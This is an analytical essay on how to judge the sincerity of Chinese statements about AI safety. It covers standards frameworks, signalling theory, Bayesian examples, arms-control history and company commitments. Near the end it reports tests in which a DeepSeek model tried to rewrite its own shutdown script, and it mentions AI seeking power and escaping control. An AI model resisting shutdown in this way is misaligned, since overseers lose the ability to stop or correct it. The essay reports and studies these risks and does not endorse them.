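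Official commentaries on the decision differ, so they don't settle the question. Sheehan found that an explainer issued with the decision mentioned AI's effects on jobs, privacy and international relations, but not the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers. A later opinion article in the *People's Daily* came much closer to those risks, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. The article is better evidence that officials were thinking about frontier AI, but the explainer probably has more authority. The study guide that Xi helped to edit outranks both, but it links AI safety to national security, which is consistent with almost any reading.

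Sheehan rightly left the clause's meaning open. He suggested watching whether the government created or strengthened institutions for testing advanced models, since their duties would be better evidence of what the clause meant than the surrounding clauses.

### Compare the wording with earlier texts

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best document for tracking changes because TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes a revised edition every September under the CAC's guidance. Each edition classifies the risks of AI and pairs them with technical countermeasures and policies. No edition is binding, but the committee has used the framework to plan standards that could be.

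TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) came out on 9 September 2024. Sheehan and Singer analysed the second edition a year later. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026.

| Edition | What was new | What the drafters repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | A classification of AI risks with countermeasures | The aims of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative |
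| 2.0 (2025) | Knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; misuse of open models; a principle on preventing loss of control; grades of risk | The basic structure and the link to the Initiative |
| 3.0 (2026) | A nine-page appendix on AI agents; a warning about AI that improves itself | The principle on loss of control; phrases from Xi's July 2026 speech |

The treatment of loss of control shows why a reader needs all three editions. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* included, at the end of a list of ethical risks, the possibility that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The second edition, published in 2025, made loss of control the subject of a governing principle and suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap", according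 to China Daily, and connected the framework with humanity's long-term survival in a commentary on the CAC's website. He was right that the subject had become more prominent, but someone who read only the second edition might think it was new.

The principle, the last of five in the third edition, was already old by 2026. The preface is new in saying that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development by improving its own models and algorithms. It adds that people should watch for the possibility that AI's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The 2024 text placed uncontrollable AI in the future, while the 2026 preface treats one possible cause of it as already visible.

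The agent appendix is also new, and takes up nine of the 48 Chinese pages. Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said on the television programme *News 1+1* that it was added because AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what an agent does on a network can now affect the physical world. He added that the framework is voluntary but that regulators can judge companies against it.

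Much of the rest is repetition. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says the third edition keeps the "core logic" of the earlier ones. The preface also refers to the four questions in Xi's July speech and borrows a heading from it, on strengthening awareness of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable (强化风险意识、确保安全可控). These phrases show that the drafters had read the speech. The opening sentence of the principles gives development and security equal weight, then makes innovation the first priority. Chinese officials have used the first half for years, and quoting it alone would make the committee sound more cautious than it is.

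Borrowing can also go the other way, and Xi's speechwriters may have taken the terms "inherent" and "secondary" risks from the framework. It already had a class of secondary risks in 2025, which Wen says covers effects on employment and ethics. If the speechwriters did take the terms from there, "secondary" means social consequences, although a foreign reader could take the two terms to mean flaws in AI models and misuse of them. The third edition's English text obscures the connection a little because it translates the same Chinese word as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

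Older phrases need the same treatment. Officials have repeated Xi's phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" since 2018. Sheehan thinks that for years it referred mainly to national security and the state's control over the technology. In 2021, a science ministry advisory committee called for keeping AI "always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative adopted the call in 2023, and Xi made it himself in 2026. The wording hardly changed, but the sources became steadily more senior, which Godwin and Miller would have noticed before any change in wording.

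Tracking wording can also exaggerate change, because a committee that publishes a new edition every September has to find something new to put in it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second edition, suggests that the yearly schedule also helped the CAC keep its influence as it became slower to issue binding rules on AI. A longer list of dangers may therefore reflect the regulator's interests as well as greater alarm. The new material on agents is more convincing evidence of change than the list's length, because the technology itself had changed.

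### Ask who was supposed to read it

In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Karson Elmgren argues that scientists who speak in Chinese to Chinese listeners, with no promotion abroad, are unlikely to be performing for foreigners. This is the best-known argument from audience. He adds that their words would mainly affect Chinese opinion, whatever the speakers intended.

Their older statements support him, partly because anyone faking concern for an audience of Western safety researchers would surely have said something different. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, later head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a coming "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people and let humanity join a grander stage of evolution, though he admitted he didn't know whether it would bring angels or devils. In 2022 Zhang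 Bo of Tsinghua worried about deepfake fraud but dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons.

Elmgren's argument makes it unlikely that the scientists are trying to impress foreigners, but it doesn't rule out other motives. Huang and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory lead institutions that depend on state support. When Zhou tells a Chinese audience that safety research lags behind capability, officials who could fund more of that research may be listening. Zhang has a commercial interest in his company's sales. Elmgren also suspects that some experts talk about AI safety to join a worldwide class of farsighted thinkers, particularly if their interest is recent and shallow.

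The most important domestic readers can be very senior. When Sheehan wrote in 2024, the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI was Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who also directs a major AI laboratory. In 2021 Gao co-authored a paper warning that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024, he described AI with general human-level abilities as a distant possibility. These views are compatible, but a reader who found only one of them would get a poor idea of what he might tell the leadership.

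Institutional documents also contain clues about their intended readers. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the 2025 framework was meant mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 issued an English translation and linked the project to Xi's global initiative, which suggests foreign readers, but it released the framework during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. The best reason to agree with Sheehan and Singer is the standards work that followed each edition. The first led to a draft plan for Chinese technical standards within four months, and ten days after the second came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. The 2026 edition was also released during cybersecurity week with a full English text, so the same argument probably applies.

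Publication only in Chinese is weaker evidence in 2026 than it was in 2015 that a text was meant for domestic readers. Foreign analysts can now translate a Chinese speech in seconds, and Chinese experts know this.

### Count across many documents

Readers who choose a few striking texts can easily find whatever they expected. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, tried to avoid this by coding 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. In April 2024 they collected government policies, company white papers and technical papers on new models. Bilingual researchers went through each document line by line and tagged passages by the risk or policy they discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. This produced 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then separately judged whether the countries'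 views on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

They found strong overlap on two risks: unreliable AI systems and too little information for users about how these systems work. Overlap was moderate on bias, robustness, interpretability, cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities", which include help with making weapons. It was weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less about policy, though both favoured consulting a range of interested groups and using AI to improve safety.

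The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told people at home. They also left out think-tank reports, so their results describe the official and corporate documents around Chinese think tanks better than the think tanks' own writing.

But the comparison uses different kinds of sources for each country. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, or 48%, against 12% of the American ones. Executive agencies and the White House supplied 85% of the American quotations, many from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The Communist Party itself supplied only 25 of the Chinese quotations, from three documents. Some of the apparent agreement between China and the United States may therefore be agreement between Chinese companies such as Alibaba and the Biden administration.

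The categories can also hide disagreement. Both countries' documents mention dangerous chemicals, for example. CAICT's test of AI models at first put them under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, and checked whether a model would produce forbidden text. The Biden order addressed whether AI would make it easier to build a weapon. A model could pass CAICT's test by refusing to answer and still make a weapon easier to build if a determined user got around the refusal. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this difference clearly and rate the overlap as moderate, but a reader who looks only at their summary table will miss the difference.

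The ratings depend on judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. Studies of this kind often report a score such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of passages and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.5, a much weaker result than 80% suggests. Siddiqui and colleagues relied on discussion and an editor's spot checks instead, so readers can't tell how often another team would have reached the same ratings.

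The documents also changed during the study. In 2024 TC260 revised a safety standard to cover the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, then removed this in a later draft. The removal did not show that Chinese officials had lost interest, because the committee covered the subject again in its framework in 2025, in more detail than before.

Even perfect coding could not show whether writers mean what they write, or which of the many risks they name they would spend money on. Similar wording may not show that two countries reached a conclusion separately, because Chinese companies read American safety papers. Tencent's white paper, for example, cites American tests of AI models. Within China, agencies copy from Xi and one another, so a reader can easily count one opinion many times.

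Foreign analysts can add to the overcounting. Elmgren discusses the 2021 paper on the dangers of advanced AI as Huang Tiejun's work, and Sheehan discusses it as Gao Wen's. The paper has seven authors, and a careless reader could count it twice as evidence that China's leading scientists are worried. A better count would group texts that share a source, weight each group by the rank of its most senior speaker, and report separately the new wording in each text.

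## How much a public statement proves

In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which the governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit warned about risks from the most capable AI systems and called for cooperation against them. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher. Even a government that wasn't worried about these risks probably would have signed. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and signing it kept China involved in international discussions of AI. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials had repeatedly said they feared exclusion from international rule-making on AI.

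A statement, a signature or a silence is evidence of worry only if it is more likely to come from a worried person than an unworried one. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in sellers, job applicants and generals, and much of their work applies to AI.

### Cheap talk

A statement can be informative even when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something a decision-maker doesn't. The expert sends a message, and the decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing strategy, the expert reveals only a range in which the truth lies. She can reveal more when the two sides want similar things.

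Suppose, for example, that a danger from AI is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100, and an official wants to spend an amount that matches the level. An expert knows the level but always wants the official to spend 10 more than that. She can't credibly report an exact figure, because she would inflate it and the official would stop believing her.

The expert can credibly use two vague messages, "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for a danger above 30. The official spends the average for the range he is told, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 30, the expert would like him to spend 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so she doesn't care which message she sends. She prefers "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted him to spend only 5 more than he would like to, she could credibly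 use three messages. If she wanted 25 more, he could learn nothing from what she said.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a speaker can convey the whole truth to a listener with identical interests, but that a listener can learn nothing from a speaker whose interests are directly opposed. Chinese and foreign governments fall between these extremes, and how far their interests align depends on the subject. An AI system that escaped human control could hurt all of them, so a Chinese expert has some reason to be honest with foreigners about that danger. The two sides have much less in common on whose companies should slow down. The expert's statements about the risk may therefore be more reliable than their statements about how to reduce it.

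Talk between governments usually carries some risk for the speaker, too. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can stand firm, back down, arm, look for new allies or strike first. A government that sounds hostile may provoke the last three responses, so others can learn something from its words alone. They learn less from reassuring words, because a government with bad intentions also wants to sound friendly. Most official Chinese statements to foreigners about AI safety are reassuring.

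### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is one that someone without the professed intention would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilize troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind.

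In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences in other ways gives two more kinds, which he called installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI.

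| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples for AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only after breaking the commitment | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens next | Test facilities; licensing and registration of algorithms |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
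| Reducible costs | At once, though following through recovers some of it | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

Real signals often mix these costs. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which is expensive to build (a sunk cost) and to maintain every year (an installment cost). In his experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a sender more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when low. He also notes that earlier studies disagree about how well costly signals work in practice, so the table is better used as a list of things to look for than as a scoring system.

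CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs. A laboratory that has already paid for a testing centre loses nothing more by ignoring the results, so its spending shows interest in testing but does not commit it to anything.

The cost of a signal also doesn't show what the sender was worried about. Chinese companies have to pay for the *anquan* assessments in the country's AI rules, which is close to CSET's example of a sunk cost. But those assessments mainly target politically sensitive output, so paying for them is almost no evidence that a company is worried about loss of control.

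CSET studied military AI, American promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of language models. It warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see costs differently from governments. So an outsider could mistake a company's ordinary business decision for a message from Beijing.

Tying hands, which means making a public promise that would be politically damaging to break, is harder in China because leaders don't face competitive elections and the party controls the press. Breaking a promise on AI might do them little harm at home. Democratic leaders aren't necessarily much more constrained. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking such a promise to an adversary.

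Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties, which also apply to China. In the power shift problem, a state makes a promise while it is weak and may not keep it once it is strong. In the type shift problem, the leaders who made a promise can be replaced or change their minds. A Chinese laboratory gives up little by promising not to build a dangerous capability that is still beyond it. As its models improve, it gives up more by keeping the promise, so keeping it becomes better evidence.

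### Putting numbers on a warning

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a reader's opinion. Let W mean that an institute's researchers are worried about frontier AI risk, and let E be what the reader observes. Then:

P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) ÷ [P(E | W) × P(W) + P(E | not W) × P(not W)]

P(W) is the reader's estimate before seeing the evidence, and P(W | E) is the estimate afterwards. P(E | W) is the chance that a worried institute would produce this evidence, and P(E | not W) is the chance that an unworried one would.

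Suppose a reader starts from even odds, so that P(W) is 0.5. All the probabilities below are invented.

| What the reader sees | Chance if worried | Chance if not worried | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning in English | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| A warning only in Chinese | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| Silence on a forbidden topic | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Silence on a permitted topic | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |

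The calculation for the first row is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.6. The English warning raises the reader's estimate that the institute is worried only from 50% to 60%, because an unworried institute also has reasons to publish one, such as pleasing foreign partners. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a worried institute is to publish the warning than an unworried one. A warning only in Chinese is therefore much better evidence, because few unworried institutes would publish one, even though a worried institute is also slightly less likely to do so (0.5 against 0.6 for English).

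The estimate in the second row depends heavily on the assumed 0.1 chance that an unworried institute would warn in Chinese. Such an institute may also have reasons to warn, such as research funding. If the chance were 0.3, the estimate would drop from 83% to about 63%.

The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who starts at 20% instead of 50% would end up at 27% after the English warning and 56% after the Chinese one. Two careful analysts can therefore agree about how informative a speech is and still disagree about whether the speaker is worried.

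The Bletchley signing would be weaker evidence of concern than even the English warning. If a worried government had a 95% chance of signing and an unworried one had an 85% chance, a reader who started out thinking it 50% likely that the government was worried should end at 53%.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and a table of percentages can make a guess look like a finding. Still, writing them down forces a reader to estimate the third column, a step that most careless interpretations of Chinese texts skip. A reader who sees a warning and thinks "a worried person would write this" hasn't considered how likely someone who wasn't worried would be to write it too.

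### What silence proves

In the table, silence on a forbidden topic counts as almost no evidence. Hardly anyone writes about the party's own misuse of AI, whatever they think of it, so an institute's silence about it is not a sign of what its researchers think. Silence on a permitted topic is more informative. If similar institutes publish freely about loss of control and one institute never does, it is probably less interested in the subject.

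Often the reader doesn't know whether the authorities have forbidden a topic. If there is an even chance that they have, averaging the two rows gives a probability of 0.675 that a worried institute stays silent and 0.945 that an unworried one does, and the estimate falls only to 42%. Uncertainty about the limits therefore makes silence weaker evidence, but not worthless.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an economic theory from 1981 in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Silence is very damaging in that theory. If several laboratories had safety test results that anyone could check, the one with the best result would publish it. Readers would then assume that the rest did worse, so the next best would publish too, and so on until only the worst kept quiet.

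This reasoning fails when authors need permission to publish. A Chinese laboratory might have to keep reassuring results secret because the authorities consider them sensitive, and readers who took its silence as a sign of bad results would be wrong. The reasoning works better for facts that the laboratory is clearly free to disclose, such as whether it tests its models at all.

An institute that says nothing in public may still put its warnings in internal reports, where outsiders can't count them. The 0.4 in the last row accounts for this, and for worried institutes that work on something else. That figure would be too low for an institute that studies computer chips.

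### Ten reports and one phrase

If ten institutes publish similar warnings in English, applying the first row of the table once for each would overstate the evidence. Ten ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58, which would raise the estimate from 50% to 98% on the basis of ten weak pieces of evidence.

But the multiplication is valid only if, once we know whether Chinese institutes are worried, seeing one warning doesn't make the next more likely. That assumption fails when the warnings all repeat an official phrase. Once Xi has said that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", worried and unworried institutes will both use the words. If the first report has a ratio of 1.5 and the other nine are equally likely either way, the estimate stays at 60%. If each of the nine has a ratio of 1.05, because some authors add a little of their own, the estimate reaches 70%.

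Even the first report may count for less than 1.5 if its author was copying too. In that case, the ten reports are instead evidence that the phrase is now official wording. One report with an original argument about how people might lose control of AI could easily be worth more than the other nine.

### An earlier test: arms control

In the case of Chinese arms control experts of the 1980s and 1990s, we know what the government did next. Like Chinese AI safety experts today, they took up ideas first developed abroad, and foreigners wondered whether they were sincere.

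A country commits itself to little when it makes a conditional promise and nobody expects the condition to be met. In 1982 China offered to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, and to join talks on further cuts, if the United States and the Soviet Union first stopped too and halved their arsenals. According to Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, the arms race was then near its peak, so China gave up very little by making the offer. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. By 1988 China was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions instead of a 50% cut, as Gill and Medeiros record in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*.

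China nevertheless joined a series of arrangements, including the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992. In January 1996 the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked why in his article "Learning Versus Adaptation". He used "learning" to mean a change in policymakers' basic beliefs and goals, and "adaptation" to mean a change in tactics while those beliefs stayed the same. A leader who has adapted may sign the same treaty as one who has learned, but is more likely to abandon it when circumstances change.

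Johnston compared China's growing participation in arms control with what its strategists wrote about security. He concluded that the evidence favoured adaptation. China had become more active and more skilled in arms control diplomacy, but its leaders still seemed to see international politics as a contest for power.

Within months, China made a much greater sacrifice by signing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. Gill and Medeiros call this the first time that China had agreed multilaterally to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. Earlier treaties, such as those on Antarctica and the seabed, had not really limited its arsenal. Chinese military scientists had deep reservations about the test ban, and *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, another article by Johnston from the mid-1990s, estimated that China could technically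 enlarge its nuclear forces two to three times.

Scholars still disagree about what the signature meant. Gill and Medeiros emphasise pressure and reputation. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen grant aid, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had protested about the test site near their borders. *Coercive Engagement* argues instead that America and others held China to commitments it had already made in public. Beijing had called for disarmament for decades, so refusing to sign would have been embarrassing. The paper stresses that American engagement worked without material coercion or side payments, but Japan's aid freeze suggests that money had some influence.

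Johnston later gave more weight to social contact. His 2008 book *Social States* finds that Chinese officials accepted more restrictions on their own country as they spent more time in international institutions. He examines three processes: mimicking others, responding to social rewards and pressure, and being persuaded. Only persuasion requires a change of mind. In a review of the book, Foot highlights the point that people may behave as a group expects without adopting its beliefs.

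Other scholars doubt that "learning" was ever the right measure. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, argues that American incentives and sanctions did much to change China's policy on weapons exports, and that American diplomacy helped to create the Chinese expert community. Gallagher thinks progress came when Chinese leaders believed that other nuclear powers were moving towards China's ideas, not from Chinese experts learning to think like Americans. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, likewise describes a separate Chinese tradition that puts military capability and secrecy ahead of reassurance.

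A reader in 1996 could reasonably have concluded that China valued something, probably its reputation, more than further nuclear tests. China's signature didn't show whether its strategists had changed their minds about nuclear weapons, and three decades of research haven't settled the question. The experts' publications would not have helped much at the time. Gill and Medeiros found that Chinese writings on arms control were mostly descriptive and explained little about how the government made policy.

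The case also shows that a statement that is easy to make can later limit what a government can do. If *Coercive Engagement* is right, China's old speeches on disarmament had this effect, though that may not have been their purpose. Americans also tended to dismiss as propaganda China's 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, yet Gallagher considers China's planning and training consistent with it. She advises judging Chinese explanations by how well words and actions match across issues and over many years. Such a record is more reliable than a single act that requires sacrifice, but it takes much longer to build.

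### How far the comparison goes

The experts are the closest parallel with AI. In both fields, a small group of Chinese specialists met foreigners regularly, learned their vocabulary and acquired official roles at home. Beijing also cared about its image in both fields, and agreed to general principles well before it accepted any limits. Medeiros describes China first accepting principles, then joining agreements, complying with them, writing them into domestic regulations and finally supporting international nonproliferation efforts. On frontier AI risk, signing the Bletchley Declaration corresponds to the first step.

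Restraint that suited a weaker China may suit a stronger one less well. In 2019 Gallagher could still write that China had not undertaken a major nuclear build-up. By 2025 Wu was describing the new challenges that China's growing nuclear capabilities posed for its approach to arms control. A similar change could happen with AI.

However, the test ban required China to stop a few visible explosions at a site that the state controlled. Many companies train AI models, much of the work looks like ordinary computing, and the economy stands to gain from AI. A promise to limit AI would therefore be harder to check and more expensive to keep. China would also have been embarrassed to reject a treaty with nearly universal support, and governments have no comparable agreement on AI.

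Chinese warnings about AI are more believable than Chinese support for disarmament was, because a Chinese AI system that escaped control could do its first damage in China, while China's arsenal mainly threatened other countries. Even rivals may want each other to avoid accidents. Sheehan notes that during the Cold War the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that even cheap talk will carry some information when interests overlap this much.

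### People who can't afford a costly signal

Readers who treat a statement as sincere only when money or a political commitment backs it will hear from ministers and laboratory directors but miss many of the people who are most worried. A doctoral student at a Communist Party school can't fund a testing centre, and a professor can't commit China to a treaty.

Bayes' rule answers part of this objection. Someone who can't send a costly signal won't send one whether or not they are worried, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the signal's absence isn't evidence either way.

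How much a sacrifice proves also depends on the person's means. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of professors who are worried about AI safety would give up a profitable line of research to work on it, and only 5% of unworried ones would. Starting from even odds, the probability that a professor is worried would rise to 86% for one who made the change and fall only to 42% for one who didn't. Making the change is therefore strong evidence of worry, while not making it is only weak evidence against. These figures assume that the change was a sacrifice. If safety research had become the easiest way to get a grant, the 5% would be far too low.

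A person's sacrifice is evidence of what they believe, not of what the government will do. Outside readers also won't see some of the most convincing sacrifices. If a scientist risked their career by telling officials in an internal report that China should build AI more slowly, only the officials who read it would have that strong evidence of the scientist's beliefs.

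## Checking public words against private talk and conduct

Outsiders rarely see what Chinese experts tell officials, but they can still check public statements. They can see whether companies and laboratories act on their warnings, talk to researchers in private, read leaks, and survey people who hold no official position. Conduct is the easiest to check because several Chinese companies have made specific safety promises.

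### The companies' promises

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. In its framework, a developer explains which dangers it tests for, which results it would consider unacceptable and how it would respond to them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists one Chinese company, Zhipu, a Tsinghua spin-off now known as Z.AI.

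In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, made similar promises at home through the China AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT runs. In the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), they promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more and support safety research. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the wording was close to that of the Seoul commitments, including a promise to have testers attack the models to look for severe threats. But CAICT answers to the ministry that regulates these companies, so even a company with no interest in frontier risk had a good reason to sign.

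CnAISDA repeated the promises in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. One objection is that the July document was only a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first set of promises. If so, readers can infer almost nothing about DeepSeek's interest in safety from its absence.

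The same article also found, more damagingly, that by autumn 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was patchy elsewhere too, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies worldwide that had published a framework by that December. The count wasn't limited to the 16 original signatories, so it can't be used to work out a compliance rate, but it does show that many foreign developers had taken a step that the Chinese signatories had not.

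### What changed in 2026

The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that by December 2026 safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry "to treat as a sideshow". Most of the evidence comes from two companies.

The first is Z.AI, which in August held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it said rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. Chinese developers usually publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Z.AI instead gave selected security partners access first, then opened the model to other users through its own servers, and released the weights only after safety evaluations. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly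 justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

The delay is better evidence than a promise, though it probably didn't cost Z.AI much money. The company could offer the model as an online service in the meantime, and telling customers that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous also advertises it.

In November Z.AI and Concordia AI published guidance on releasing such models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded or see what users do with them, and a user can often remove a model's safety training with a little further training. The framework therefore advises developers to test what a skilled attacker could make the model do, and to set stricter limits than for a model that stays on the company's servers. Developers can release a model in the green zone in full,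 but should stage or restrict the release of one in the yellow zone and suspend the release of one in the red zone.

This only partly meets Z.AI's Seoul promise, because most of it is advice to developers in general rather than limits on Z.AI. Its list of risks also leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues say they omitted it because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse, although they keep it among the red lines for deciding whether to release a model.

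The second company is DeepSeek, which published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers for unreleased models:

- **L1** models are less capable in the relevant field than the best open-weight model available. DeepSeek can release them after an ordinary safety assessment.
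- **L2** models match or beat the best open-weight model but not the leading models that companies keep on their own servers. They need further analysis, protective measures and the approval of a new ethics committee.
- **L3** models match or beat those leading models too. The committee can approve the release of their weights only if an assessment finds enough of a margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines.

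DeepSeek will test every model it plans to release as open weights without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters don't come with the download. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek may not have been responding to that report, since a week is a short time to write a policy and set up a committee.

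A weakness of the tiers is that they measure a model against its competitors. A model in L3 today could fall into L1 in a year without becoming any less dangerous, because other companies had released stronger ones. The reasoning is that a release adds little risk if people can already download something equally capable. Tse and colleagues accept that argument but warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

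Voluntary policies also depend on the company's willingness to follow them. DeepSeek's committee consists of its own staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for Chinese readers of the business news site Yicai, Liu (2026) doubted that companies would keep such promises when safety conflicted with profit. She compared DeepSeek with OpenAI, which said in November that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic, which postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek has published its rules, but it isn't yet known to have faced a hard decision under them.

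Concordia AI appears in nearly all of this evidence. It tested the DeepSeek model, praised Z.AI's delay, wrote the November guidance with Z.AI and helped to write the red lines that DeepSeek's policy cites. Concordia is small and has no formal power, but it has evidently influenced Chinese companies. A reader who counts these events as separate signs of concern will therefore overestimate how widely that concern has spread.

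### How often companies publish tests

The broadest count of company conduct, by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, is much less encouraging. It covers 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 releases had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, or 95%.

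These figures cover only published results, and the companies may have run other tests privately. The count also begins in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, and gives a minor update the same weight as a company's best model. Without a similar count for American companies, it can't show how far behind the Chinese ones are. Still, nine in 857 is a poor record even after allowing for these limitations.

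Chinese companies do a lot of legally required testing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, reports that developers had registered 302 AI systems with the government since the generative AI rules of 2023. Registration involves tests for problems such as forbidden content and discrimination. Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter article for an American think tank, argues that companies worry more about breaking these rules than about catastrophic risks, because a politically sensitive answer could immediately endanger their business. So a company's silence on frontier risk may simply reflect which mistakes the state punishes.

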